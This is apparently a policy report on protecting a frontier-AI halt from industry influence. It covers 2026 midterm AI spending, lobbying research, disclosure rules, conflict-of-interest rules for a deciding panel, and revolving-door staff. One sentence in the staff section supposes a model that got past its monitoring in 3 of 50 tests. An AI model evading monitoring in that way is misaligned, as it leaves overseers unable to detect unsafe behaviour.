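Published totals for AI money in the 2026 midterm elections range from $29 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines spending by the crypto and AI industries. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses the figure for AI super PACs alone from White's tracker. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) includes individual donors as well as groups on the safety-minded side. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts only what pro-industry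 groups had spent directly on candidates.

Other totals are for money raised. CNBC (2026) used figures the groups provided, while Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added up gifts from AI companies, executives and investors.

| Amount in dollars | What it counts | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 200 million | Money the two main networks say they have raised | Early July | CNBC |
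| Over 180 million | Gifts to super PACs and to non-profits with undisclosed donors | Late September | Campaign Legal Center |
| 250 million | Election spending by crypto and AI groups | Early November | White |
| 79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 races for Congress | Early November | Sataua |
| 48 million | Spending by safety-minded groups and individuals | Mid-October | Curi |
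| Over 29 million | Direct spending by pro-industry groups | Late October | Rouhandeh |

The spending figures roughly agree. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), put the cryptocurrency industry's share at 170 million dollars, which leaves about 80 million for AI. The safety side's 48 million and the industry side's 29 million add up to 77 million. The close match is partly coincidence, since Curi's figure stops three weeks before the election and includes personal donations that did not pass through super PACs.

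The amount raised is harder to establish. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than 140 million dollars, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July, its three super PACs had reported 75.8 million to the election authorities, according to Citation Needed. The affiliated non-profit may hold some of the difference, and some may have been pledges that donors never paid. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave 25 million, but he withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Leading the Future also moved 20 million to its two partisan committees, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported, so adding up all three committees' receipts counts that money twice.

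By July, Public First's super PACs had reported receiving 9.2 million dollars but spending 20.8 million, probably because committees must report large election spending within a day or two and donations much later. Their parent non-profit claimed to have raised more than 80 million dollars by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic is a major donor to the non-profit, though Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred the use of its money on elections.

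A halt may lack wealthy defenders even though the safety side has spent more. Public First campaigns for safeguards, and Amodei, who personally gave it $1 million, wants a slower pace without a halt. Both networks might oppose a member of Congress who voted to keep a halt.

### What the election money achieved

Leading the Future won all three Republican primaries it entered on one day in March, after spending at least 500,000 dollars on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Both networks then turned to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars against him, and Public First spent about 15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later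 endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Leading the Future's spending achieved very little if the aim was to elect an ally of the industry, though it may have been worth the money as a way to frighten other candidates.

Leading the Future spent only about 10 million dollars on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over 20 million left at the end. Its largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two linked super PACs spent 4.8 million dollars to support her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. Republicans the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost. The North Carolina candidate, Laurie Buckhout, was one of the three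 winners from March.

Safety-minded groups also had mixed results. Public First spent about $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost. In Florida it spent $857,000 supporting a Republican challenger to Jared Moskowitz, but Moskowitz, a Democrat, won with $260,000 in support from Leading the Future. Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, even though a conservative AI group spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent. A candidate can evidently take that position and win a competitive state, at least in a good year for Democrats.

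It is hard to draw conclusions from these races, mainly because it was a very good year for Democrats. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that they won control of Congress amid widespread anger about data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI lost that night too, according to Gioino (2026) in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*. Graham might have lost by more without the industry's money, or she might have won if Andrews had not been able to use it against her.

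Win rates are even less informative, because a group can raise its own by choosing easy races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was 91 per cent overall but only 56 per cent in the competitive races, little better than chance. The money may still have contributed to those 10 wins, since Fairshake could have been supporting weaker candidates.

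Election results are also a weak guide to how members will vote afterwards. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have reduced it. The same may be true of AI. One donor to safety-minded candidates told Curi that he donated because politicians might otherwise feel unable to speak. If the threat of election spending did keep some members quiet about AI, they would have faced no opposition from these groups, and their races would not appear in tallies of AI spending.

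### Research on whether lobbying changes outcomes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, tracks 98 issues over about four years from 1999. The researchers chose the issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on. On roughly six issues in ten, policy had not changed by the end, and where it did change, the change was usually substantial. The side with more lobbying money or campaign contributions won about half the time, as it would have by chance. The side with more allies among senior government officials won roughly three times in four.

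The political scientists did not conclude that money is useless. Existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, so a rich group that defends it may appear to gain nothing. Coalitions are mixed, often with a large company on each side. Groups may also spend most when they expect to lose, which would hide the effect of the spending.

Other research suggests that lobbying can be profitable even when it rarely decides the outcome. The economist Karam Kang studied energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, and estimated in 2016 that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but that the average return was over 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much. The same logic applies to the earlier example of the developer that pays 50 million dollars for one percentage point. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz found a much larger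 return in 2009, about 220 dollars in tax savings for every dollar that companies spent lobbying for a tax break on foreign profits. Their figure is weaker evidence of influence, because companies that did not lobby could also use the tax break.

Good experimental evidence indicates that contributions help people get meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. The group described the supporters as campaign donors in some requests, chosen at random, and only as constituents in the rest. Members of Congress and senior staff attended three to four times as often when they expected donors. Getting a meeting does not guarantee a vote, but on a technical subject such as frontier AI, the people who get meetings may supply most of what a member knows.

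### When a halt becomes the status quo

Baumgartner and his co-authors' results should encourage anyone who wants a halt to last. Once a halt is law, it is the existing policy, and the industry has to do the difficult work of changing it. A bill to end it would need a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Leading the Future itself told Curi that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, the same number usually needed to repeal it.

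The advantage disappears if the halt expires unless Congress renews it, because the industry then needs only to prevent a vote. From the early 1980s, for example, Congress banned new drilling off much of the US coast through a provision in each year's spending law, so opponents of drilling needed a majority every year. In 2008, with petrol prices at a record, Congress left the provision out and the ban lapsed. The crude oil export ban had no expiry date, so oil producers needed a majority to end it. It lasted until 2015, seven years longer than the drilling ban, although by then the rapid growth of American oil production had made it very costly for producers. Oil exports and drilling are different enough that the comparison proves little by itself.

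Of the two bills that Sanders introduced in 2026, the data-centre moratorium could be ended only by a new law, so inaction by Congress would leave it in place. The Sanders-Casar pause would end without a fresh vote. If the new department ended it too early, Congress would have to pass a new law to reverse that decision, and inaction would leave the mistake in place.

A halt would also be an unusual status quo. Most of the policies in the 98 cases had been in place for years, and companies had adapted to them. Congress would probably impose a halt after a frightening incident, against the wishes of very rich companies whose losses would grow every month while public attention faded. And since senior officials' support mattered more than money in the 98 cases, a president who wanted development to resume might be a greater threat to the halt than any super PAC. These differences suggest that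 being the status quo would protect a halt less than the study found on average, though a 60-vote requirement would still be a serious obstacle to lifting it.

### Disclosure, contact logs and limits on money

A halt statute could not simply cap election spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on independent spending. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the protection of independent spending to corporations, and a federal appeals court soon ruled that groups that only spend independently may accept unlimited donations, which created super PACs. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules, wants to overturn this framework. That would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, and the designer of a halt cannot count on either. Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on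 donations to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the following year.

Disclosure rules have firmer legal support, because eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld them. But current rules let a non-profit such as Public First Action or Leading the Future's affiliate pay for political advertising without naming most of its donors. Leading the Future also routed more than 30 million dollars through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Congress could require groups that campaign on a halt to name the original source of large gifts, and to do it within days while a decision is pending. A narrow rule would be legally safer, because in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that all charities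 give the state a list of their main donors.

Whether disclosure changes behaviour is less certain. Voters in South Carolina heard about the money behind Graham because it was public, and her opponent used that information effectively. Disclosure probably has less effect when voters don't care about the issue, or when the donor has a reassuring name such as "Americans for Safe Progress".

A company's lobbying reports must state how much it spent, which issues and bills it lobbied on, and whether it approached the House, the Senate or a particular agency, but they do not have to name the members or officials it met. A public contact log would fill this gap. For each meeting or call about the halt, the member's office would publish the date, who attended, whom they represented, what they asked for, and any draft text they left behind. A journalist could then compare a company's draft with a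 later amendment.

Canada and Ireland already have public registers of lobbying contacts. Canadian lobbyists must report arranged conversations with ministers, members of parliament and senior officials every month. Irish lobbyists file three times a year and must state what result they wanted. The registers show who met whom, but there is little good evidence on whether they make policy less favourable to the people who lobby. They also miss some contacts. In Canada, for example, a chance conversation at a dinner does not count as an arranged meeting, so a determined lobbyist can avoid reporting by seeking out such encounters. Logs also take staff time and could deter an employee who wants to warn a member about a dangerous model, so whistleblowers need an exemption. Congress could adopt a log through its own rules. It would be most useful if it began on the day a halt took effect, since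 much of the drafting would happen long before a vote.

Limits on gifts are the easiest remedy to defend in court but probably the least useful here. House and Senate rules already forbid members to accept most gifts from lobbyists, and few members would change their vote on frontier AI over a gift. Fundraising matters more, and many US states restrict campaign contributions while their legislature is in session, especially from lobbyists. Congress could similarly bar members from soliciting or accepting money from parties in the register of interests while a bill to lift the halt is before them. Courts have upheld some of these restrictions and struck down others, so a ban would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered a short period and a specific list of donors. Federal law also bans companies with government contracts from contributing to federal elections. A federal appeals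 court upheld that ban in 2015, and Congress could try to extend it to companies that hold or seek an AI charter. Executives and investors could still give as individuals, as Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz did when they supplied most of Leading the Future's money.

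## Conflict-of-interest rules for the members of a deciding panel

Shares, consulting fees and research grants matter more than campaign money in influencing members of an expert panel, because members don't run for office. In February 2005 a US panel voted on a question much like whether to lift a halt, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked 32 outside experts whether the benefits of the painkiller Vioxx justified selling it again. The drug company Merck had withdrawn Vioxx five months earlier, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

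### The Vioxx vote

The panel voted 17 to 15 for Vioxx. Ten of its members had recently consulted for companies with a stake in such drugs, according to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The companies were Merck; Pfizer, which made the similar painkillers Celebrex and Bextra; and Novartis, which hoped to sell another. The ten voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx. Without them, the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against it. They also voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on sale, which the panel supported by 17 to 13 with two abstentions. Without them, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against keeping it on sale.

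Given how the other 22 members voted, Vioxx needed at least nine of those ten votes, since eight would have produced a 16–16 tie. If the ten had split as the others did, about four would have voted yes and Vioxx would have lost by roughly 12 to 20. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because distributing the 17 yes votes at random among the 32 members would give a particular group of ten nine or more only about 6 times in 1,000.

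None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. In an internal FDA memo, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) noted that the practising rheumatologists on the panel strongly favoured keeping Bextra available. Rheumatologists see arthritis patients whom these drugs help, and they are also the doctors a painkiller company would most like to hire, so their specialty could explain both their consulting work and their votes. The count also combines ties to different companies, although a member who had consulted only for Pfizer had, if anything, a financial reason to keep Vioxx off the market.

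The list of ties may also be incomplete, because the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a frequent critic of the FDA, compiled it from public records, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

The vote did less harm than it might have because it was only advisory. In April the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra despite the panel's majority, and Merck decided not to bring Vioxx back, the Center for Public Integrity reported. A panel with the power to lift a halt would have no regulator above it to correct a bad vote, so it needs stricter rules than the FDA had.

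The FDA had known about some of the ties. According to CBS News, an official read out a statement before the meeting clearing the members on the grounds that the agenda involved "issues of broad applicability and there are no products being approved". The FDA later said it had found conflicts of interest and given 19 participants waivers, which let them take part anyway. It believed that none of the conflicts had affected the recommendations. A vote to lift an industry-wide halt would also be an issue of broad applicability and would approve no particular product. If a halt statute made the same exception, its conflict-of-interest rules would be weakest for the panel's most important vote.

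### Evidence from other FDA panels

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied the transcripts of 221 FDA drug-panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members' appearances ended in recusal from the meeting. They also compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, which controls for differences in drug quality. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. The ratio was 1.20 for ties to a competitor. It was 0.74 for ties to the drug's own maker, but only 11 meetings had usable data for this comparison, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.39 to 1.39.

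The result for competitors is odd, because one might expect a competitor's consultant to want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with any tie tend to be friendlier to the industry in general. They also suggest that the FDA had already screened out the people with the largest stakes in the drug's maker.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted votes without the conflicted members, as the Times did for Vioxx, for the 43 meetings where they could. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed. The figure of 31 means less than it seems to, because removing any two members from a 12–0 vote also reduces the margin. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took the unchanged outcomes as proof that the agency's rules were working. A simpler explanation is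 that few votes were close. The Vioxx meeting fell outside the study's period, and the study would have excluded it anyway because the FDA classed it as a general meeting.

In a larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Her odds ratios imply that if a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review, a member with ties only to that company would have had a chance of about 60 per cent, and a member who served on advisory boards only for that company about 83 per cent. For members with ties to both the company and its competitors, the chance would have been about 54 per cent, too close to 50 to distinguish from no effect. The causation may run the other way, since companies probably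 pick advisers who already like their products.

The finding about people with several ties does not carry over to an industry-wide halt. Approval of one drug often reduces its competitors' sales, so someone who consults for all the companies has interests that partly cancel out. When a panel votes to end a halt for everyone, all the developers gain, so a member who consults for three of them has three ties that favor a yes vote. A decision to grant one company a charter under the Sanders-Casar bill is closer to a drug approval.

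Studies disagree about whether financial ties affect panel members' votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found little significant evidence that FDA panel members voted in line with their financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. Financial ties probably shift votes slightly on average, and exclusive, close ties may shift them much more.

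Even a slight shift in how a few members lean can matter on a small panel. If nine members vote independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of voting to lift a halt, the chance of a majority for lifting is also 50 per cent. If three of them have ties that raise their own chances to 60 per cent, the chance of a majority rises to 58 per cent. If the ties raise their chances to 83 per cent, it rises to about 77 per cent. Even the rise to 58 per cent would be worth nearly 1 billion dollars to the hypothetical developer in the earlier example.

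### What US and EU law already require

A US panel could build on Section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208), which forbids executive-branch employees to take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests. It also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation the person works for or helps to run, and a prospective employer with whom the person is negotiating. Part-time experts on government panels usually fall under it as "special government employees". An offender can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. The section does not apply to the president or to members of Congress, so it would not help if Congress itself decided whether to lift the halt.

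GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office that works for Congress, describes two kinds of conflict-of-interest waiver. An agency may grant the first if the person's interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. It may grant the second, which is only for members of advisory panels, if the need for the person's service outweighs the potential conflict. That test sets no upper limit on the person's stake, so an agency that badly wants a particular expert can justify a waiver for almost any stake. The FDA's recent waivers have been more modest. In January 2025 it let a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms join a meeting on an injection for leg pain, partly because the shares made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property.

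Section 208 covers only present interests, so a scientist whose consulting contract with a developer ended last week may have no conflict under it. A separate ethics regulation covers relationships that could make a person appear biased, including consulting work in the past year. The agency can still authorise that person to take part, and it normally cannot publish the authorisation. The FDA granted 123 such authorisations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to GAO.

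The other gap is an exemption in the ethics regulations. A part-time adviser may take part in a matter that affects a whole class of companies, even if the adviser's own employer is one of them, as long as the matter doesn't affect that employer specially. Under a generous reading, an employee of a developer could help decide whether to lift a halt on all developers. A halt statute should bar panel members from using this exemption.

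The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, and alerts it to serious risks. Under Article 68, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must make a public declaration of interests.

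The EU rule is simpler than the American one and stricter about developers, since Article 68 includes no waiver. But the article sets no limit on how recently a job or grant may have ended, so that is largely up to the officials who select the experts. It also requires independence only from providers, so an investor in a developer, a chip maker's consultant or a campaigner against AI could argue that it does not exclude them, although their declarations should reveal the connection. Because the panel can only advise, its rules have not been tested under the pressure that a binding vote on a halt would bring.

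### What members should disclose

A disclosure form should ask for every tie to the companies and groups in the register of interests. It should cover shares and options, jobs, consulting, speaking fees, patents, grants, free computing time, unpaid advisory roles and job offers, for the member and the member's spouse, over the past three years. It should ask for names and amounts, because people apparently disclose little beyond what a form requires. In 2002 the FDA began to require more detail about conflicts at meetings on specific products, and Lurie and colleagues found that members then complied at least 94 per cent of the time. But the new policy did not require the names of competitors, and the share of conflicts with a competitor's name attached fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

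Someone also has to check what members disclose. According to GAO, the FDA relies on members' own disclosures because its officials regard other sources as unreliable or not directly relevant. A body deciding whether to lift a halt could do better by requiring each developer to list everyone it pays for outside advice or research, and comparing those lists with the members' disclosures. American drug companies already have to tell the government about most of their payments to doctors, and the government publishes this information.

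Disclosure alone is a weak remedy. The FDA's 2002 disclosure policy had little effect on how many advisory committee members had conflicts or withdrew. Disclosure may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from making decisions about frontier AI, but a panel shouldn't assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

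### Which stakes should disqualify a member

The rules should therefore bar some people from voting. The table below gives suggested criteria for a panel that decides on an industry-wide halt.

| Stake | Suggested rule | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares or options in a developer, chip maker or data-centre firm | Sell before appointment or do not serve | Their value could jump on the day of the vote |
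| Present job or consulting contract with such a company | No vote | The company can end the income |
| Past job or consulting contract | No vote for two years | Loyalties and hopes of more work may outlast the contract |
| Grant or free computing time from a developer | No vote if the member's own research depends on it | The developer can decline to renew it |
| Spouse's job at a developer | No vote | The household shares the salary and often the options |
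| Broad investment fund | Disclose only | Almost everyone with a pension has one |

Options need particular attention because they can be worth far more than a salary, and a rule that counted only shares would miss them. A person with options to buy 10,000 shares at 40 dollars each gains 100,000 dollars if the share price rises from 50 to 60 dollars. This 20 per cent rise in the share price doubles the value of the options.

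Grants are harder to judge. A developer may give a university millions for a new building while a professor in another department gets nothing, and excluding everyone at the university would rule out good candidates. The rule in the table is therefore based on whether the money supports the member's own work. The member's department head may still care about the building, so the grant belongs on the disclosure form.

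Some conflicts begin only after the vote. The journal Science investigated doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, and found widespread company payments or research support after the meetings. The FDA's safeguards were not designed to prevent this. A company can influence members without promising anything in advance if they know that it tends to reward people who support it. A halt statute could forbid members to accept money from any company in the register for two years after they leave the panel, and could limit their later jobs with rules like those for officials.

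### Recusal, divestment and waivers

Recusal suits a panel that makes many decisions, because a member can sit out one company's charter application and vote on the next. It suits a single vote on a halt much less well, because a member who must withdraw from that vote has little reason to be on the panel. Recusal can also remove the person the panel most needs. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist took part in an FDA meeting on whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Appointing at least one alternate in advance for each essential specialty would reduce this risk. A recused member should also leave the room during the discussion, because a respected colleague can sway several votes just by speaking.

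Selling the stake, or divestment, removes the financial interest and lets the panel keep the expert. It works best for shares that trade on a stock exchange. Employees of a private AI company often can't sell when they want to, and even after a company lists, its staff usually have to wait several months. Tax can also deter a sale, since a researcher who received shares when they were almost worthless and now sells them for $5 million could owe about $1 million in federal tax. US law lets full-time executive-branch officials postpone such a tax bill if they must sell to avoid a conflict and then put the money into government bonds or broad funds. Special government employees are excluded, but Congress could extend the relief to panel members. Some people will object to a tax break for rich engineers, though it would cost very little for a panel of nine.

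A limit on waivers keeps exceptions from undermining the rule. In 2007 Congress capped the number that the FDA could grant and lowered the cap each year until 2012, when it removed the cap. Two studies cited by GAO found that waivers became less frequent between 1997 and 2011 or 2012, and associated the drop after late 2008 with the 2007 law. Waivers remained uncommon after the cap was removed, with the annual number ranging from zero to almost 4 per cent of meeting participants from 2015 to 2024. That suggests the FDA had learned to manage without them, although it may also have been inviting fewer people with conflicts.

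The statute governing a halt could allow one waiver on a panel of nine, and none for anyone who holds shares or options. An ethics office should decide whether to grant it, because whoever appoints the members will want them seated. The office should publish the size of the stake and its reasons at least 15 days before the meeting, as the FDA must. The statute should also set the criteria for a waiver rather than leave them to an agency. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to issue guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests, and GAO found in March 2026 that the agency still hadn't done so. The FDA had withdrawn its older guidance, a ten-step procedure, in 2019.

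### Hearing conflicted experts without giving them a vote

A person with a disqualifying stake can still tell the panel what they know. Lurie and colleagues report that one FDA adviser, who had to withdraw from a meeting because he had invented a competing product, disclosed his interest and spoke in the meeting's public session. A developer's chief scientist could likewise explain how a new model's safeguards work, take questions for a day and leave before the members deliberate.

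Witnesses can still distort what a panel hears. The 2026 review found that public speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in a drug's favour, with odds three to six times those of other speakers. At 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, 43 per cent of public speakers reported a conflict, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Some probably came because a company invited them. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting.

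The FDA encourages members of the public to disclose their interests but doesn't require it. A panel deciding whether to lift a halt should require every witness to disclose theirs, including who paid for their trip. It should also choose some of the witnesses and pay their expenses, because otherwise the parties with the most money will supply most of the testimony. Outsiders would still need to check developers' claims about their own models.

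### Whether enough independent experts exist

The best argument against strict rules is that nearly everyone who understands frontier AI has worked for its developers or taken their money. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than any university has, and companies publish only part of what they learn. A panel without insiders might misread technical evidence or accept a developer's flawed explanation, so strict rules could increase the industry's influence.

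Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of FDA panel members dropped sharply after Congress effectively excluded those with financial conflicts. According to GAO, the cancer panel received 24 of the 51 conflict-of-interest waivers granted to the FDA's non-opioid drug panels between June 2018 and September 2024. Cancer researchers often work closely with drug companies, and AI researchers may have even closer ties to developers.

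But 24 waivers is not many for a panel that issued 673 invitations in that time. Lurie and colleagues also found that 7 of 16 FDA committees kept their rate of conflicts at or below 20 per cent, so good recruiting evidently helps. The FDA has to fill about 30 committees, while a halt would need one panel of perhaps 15 people, including alternates. A government that offered full-time posts at a good salary could probably find 15 people in a field that employs many thousands, even if some had to sell shares first.

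A vote on lifting a halt would depend partly on whether the tests were sound, whether thieves could steal the model, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. Statisticians, computer-security specialists and engineers who have certified aircraft or reactors could judge much of that without having built a frontier model. Two or three members should have direct experience of training large models, and the rest could question insiders as witnesses.

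The objection is strongest against long waiting periods. A researcher who left a developer three years ago has had time to lose old loyalties, but much of what they knew about the newest models will be out of date because AI has changed so fast. Two years is a compromise, and a panel might accept one year for a former employee who has sold every share. The objection doesn't justify letting people vote while they own shares in a developer or draw a salary from one, because they can tell the panel everything they know as witnesses.

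### Ties to advocacy groups

A paid campaigner for a permanent ban on frontier AI would be no more impartial than a developer's consultant. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence of influence on FDA panel members' votes from associations with advocacy groups than from money. The same rules should therefore apply to both sides. Staff and board members of any group that campaigns for or against a halt should not vote on it, and neither should a researcher whose salary depends on such a group or its main donor. Someone who has only signed an open letter or paid a membership fee should be allowed to serve after disclosing it.

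Section 208 alone would probably not cover panel members' ties to advocacy groups, because it would be hard to prove that lifting a halt would directly affect a non-profit's finances. The regulation on the appearance of bias covers active participation in an organisation, but it allows members to be secretly authorised to take part in a decision anyway. The halt statute would need to name advocacy ties explicitly.

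Advocacy groups can also be a hidden link to companies. FDA panels include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who are supposed to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked which groups these people were active in and who funded the groups. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11 per cent, the maker of the drug under review funded the group. Members often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The part of the FDA's form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the form.

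Some AI safety groups and funders also have financial ties to AI companies. A panel member from Public First, for example, would be tied both to a safety campaign and to Anthropic, which has donated to the group. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI and led an early investment round in Anthropic. A disclosure form that covered only a member's own income would miss both connections, so it should also cover who funds any group in which the member is active.

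A rule that treats developers and their critics alike may still affect them unequally. Philanthropists pay for much of the research on AI risk done outside companies, and some of them also fund campaigns, so the rule could exclude a large share of the developers' best-informed critics. Excluded critics could still testify, and the ethics office could use its one waiver for a critic or an insider. But a panel that lost most of its critics and kept people who sympathize with the industry without having a disqualifying tie to it would not be balanced. Whoever appoints the panel should check for this imbalance before the first meeting.

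Conflict-of-interest rules should treat a panel member's opinions differently from financial interests. Before the Vioxx meeting, the FDA told one of its own advisers, Curt Furberg, not to attend because he had taken a position on the safety of these drugs. An FDA official said it would be difficult to expect objectivity from someone who had written a paper on the subject, according to BioSpace's *FDA Removes Panel Member From Drug Review*. The Pink Sheet's *FDA May Allow Furberg To Participate In COX-2 Advisory Committee* reported that the agency later invited him back. Furberg's analysis had suggested that Bextra was dangerous, and two months after the meeting the FDA asked Pfizer to stop selling it. If a panel on AI excluded everyone who had published a finding about the risks, it would lose many of the people who had studied them. But a member who has publicly promised to vote a certain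 way whatever the evidence shows should not serve.

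## Officials and staff who come from industry or leave for it

Panel members with no financial ties to industry may still vote on the basis of a paper written by staff who have them. Staff choose the paper's evidence, describe the uncertain results and set out the options. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* mentions a recent case at the US Treasury, where staff who had come from the Big Four accounting firms helped draft tax rules that benefited their former clients. They later returned to those firms with promotions and higher pay.

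### How a career can affect a draft

A past job can leave a person loyal to an old employer, which is one source of cultural capture. An engineer who used to run a developer's safety tests may trust those tests. When she drafts the case for lifting a halt, she may see no reason for an outsider to repeat them, even though she gains nothing from this view.

The hope of a future job can influence officials without anyone promising them anything, as with the advisers whom drug companies paid after a vote. Suppose a model got past its monitoring in 3 of 50 tests. A drafter who wants to work for the developer might write that monitoring succeeded 94 per cent of the time, which is true but sounds much better. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that whistleblower protection and other anti-corruption measures achieve little in such cases, because there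 is no agreement to expose.

An official may also keep investments in the industry. A drafter who owns shares in a chip maker gains when a halt ends, even if he has never worked for the industry and never will. Selling the shares would remove that financial interest, but not loyalty to a former employer or the hope of a future job in the industry.

### Patent examiners, SEC lawyers and SEC accountants

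The best evidence that future jobs can bias decisions comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these firms were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners approved 8 to 12 more of every 100 applications from firms that later hired them than from other firms, an increase of 12.6 to 17.6 per cent.

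Examiners' leniency towards their future employers is unlikely to be explained by a preference for working at firms that file good applications. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialty, so examiners could not simply pick easy ones. They were also lenient, though less so, towards other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, which suggests that they wanted to please several possible employers. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that went to an examiner's future employer later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, a sign that weaker inventions were getting through.

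By contrast, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawyers who left for private law firms had won more than their colleagues in cases that ended in damages. The study followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, of whom about 31 per cent left for such firms. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this defence work, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages and a greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

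On certain measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

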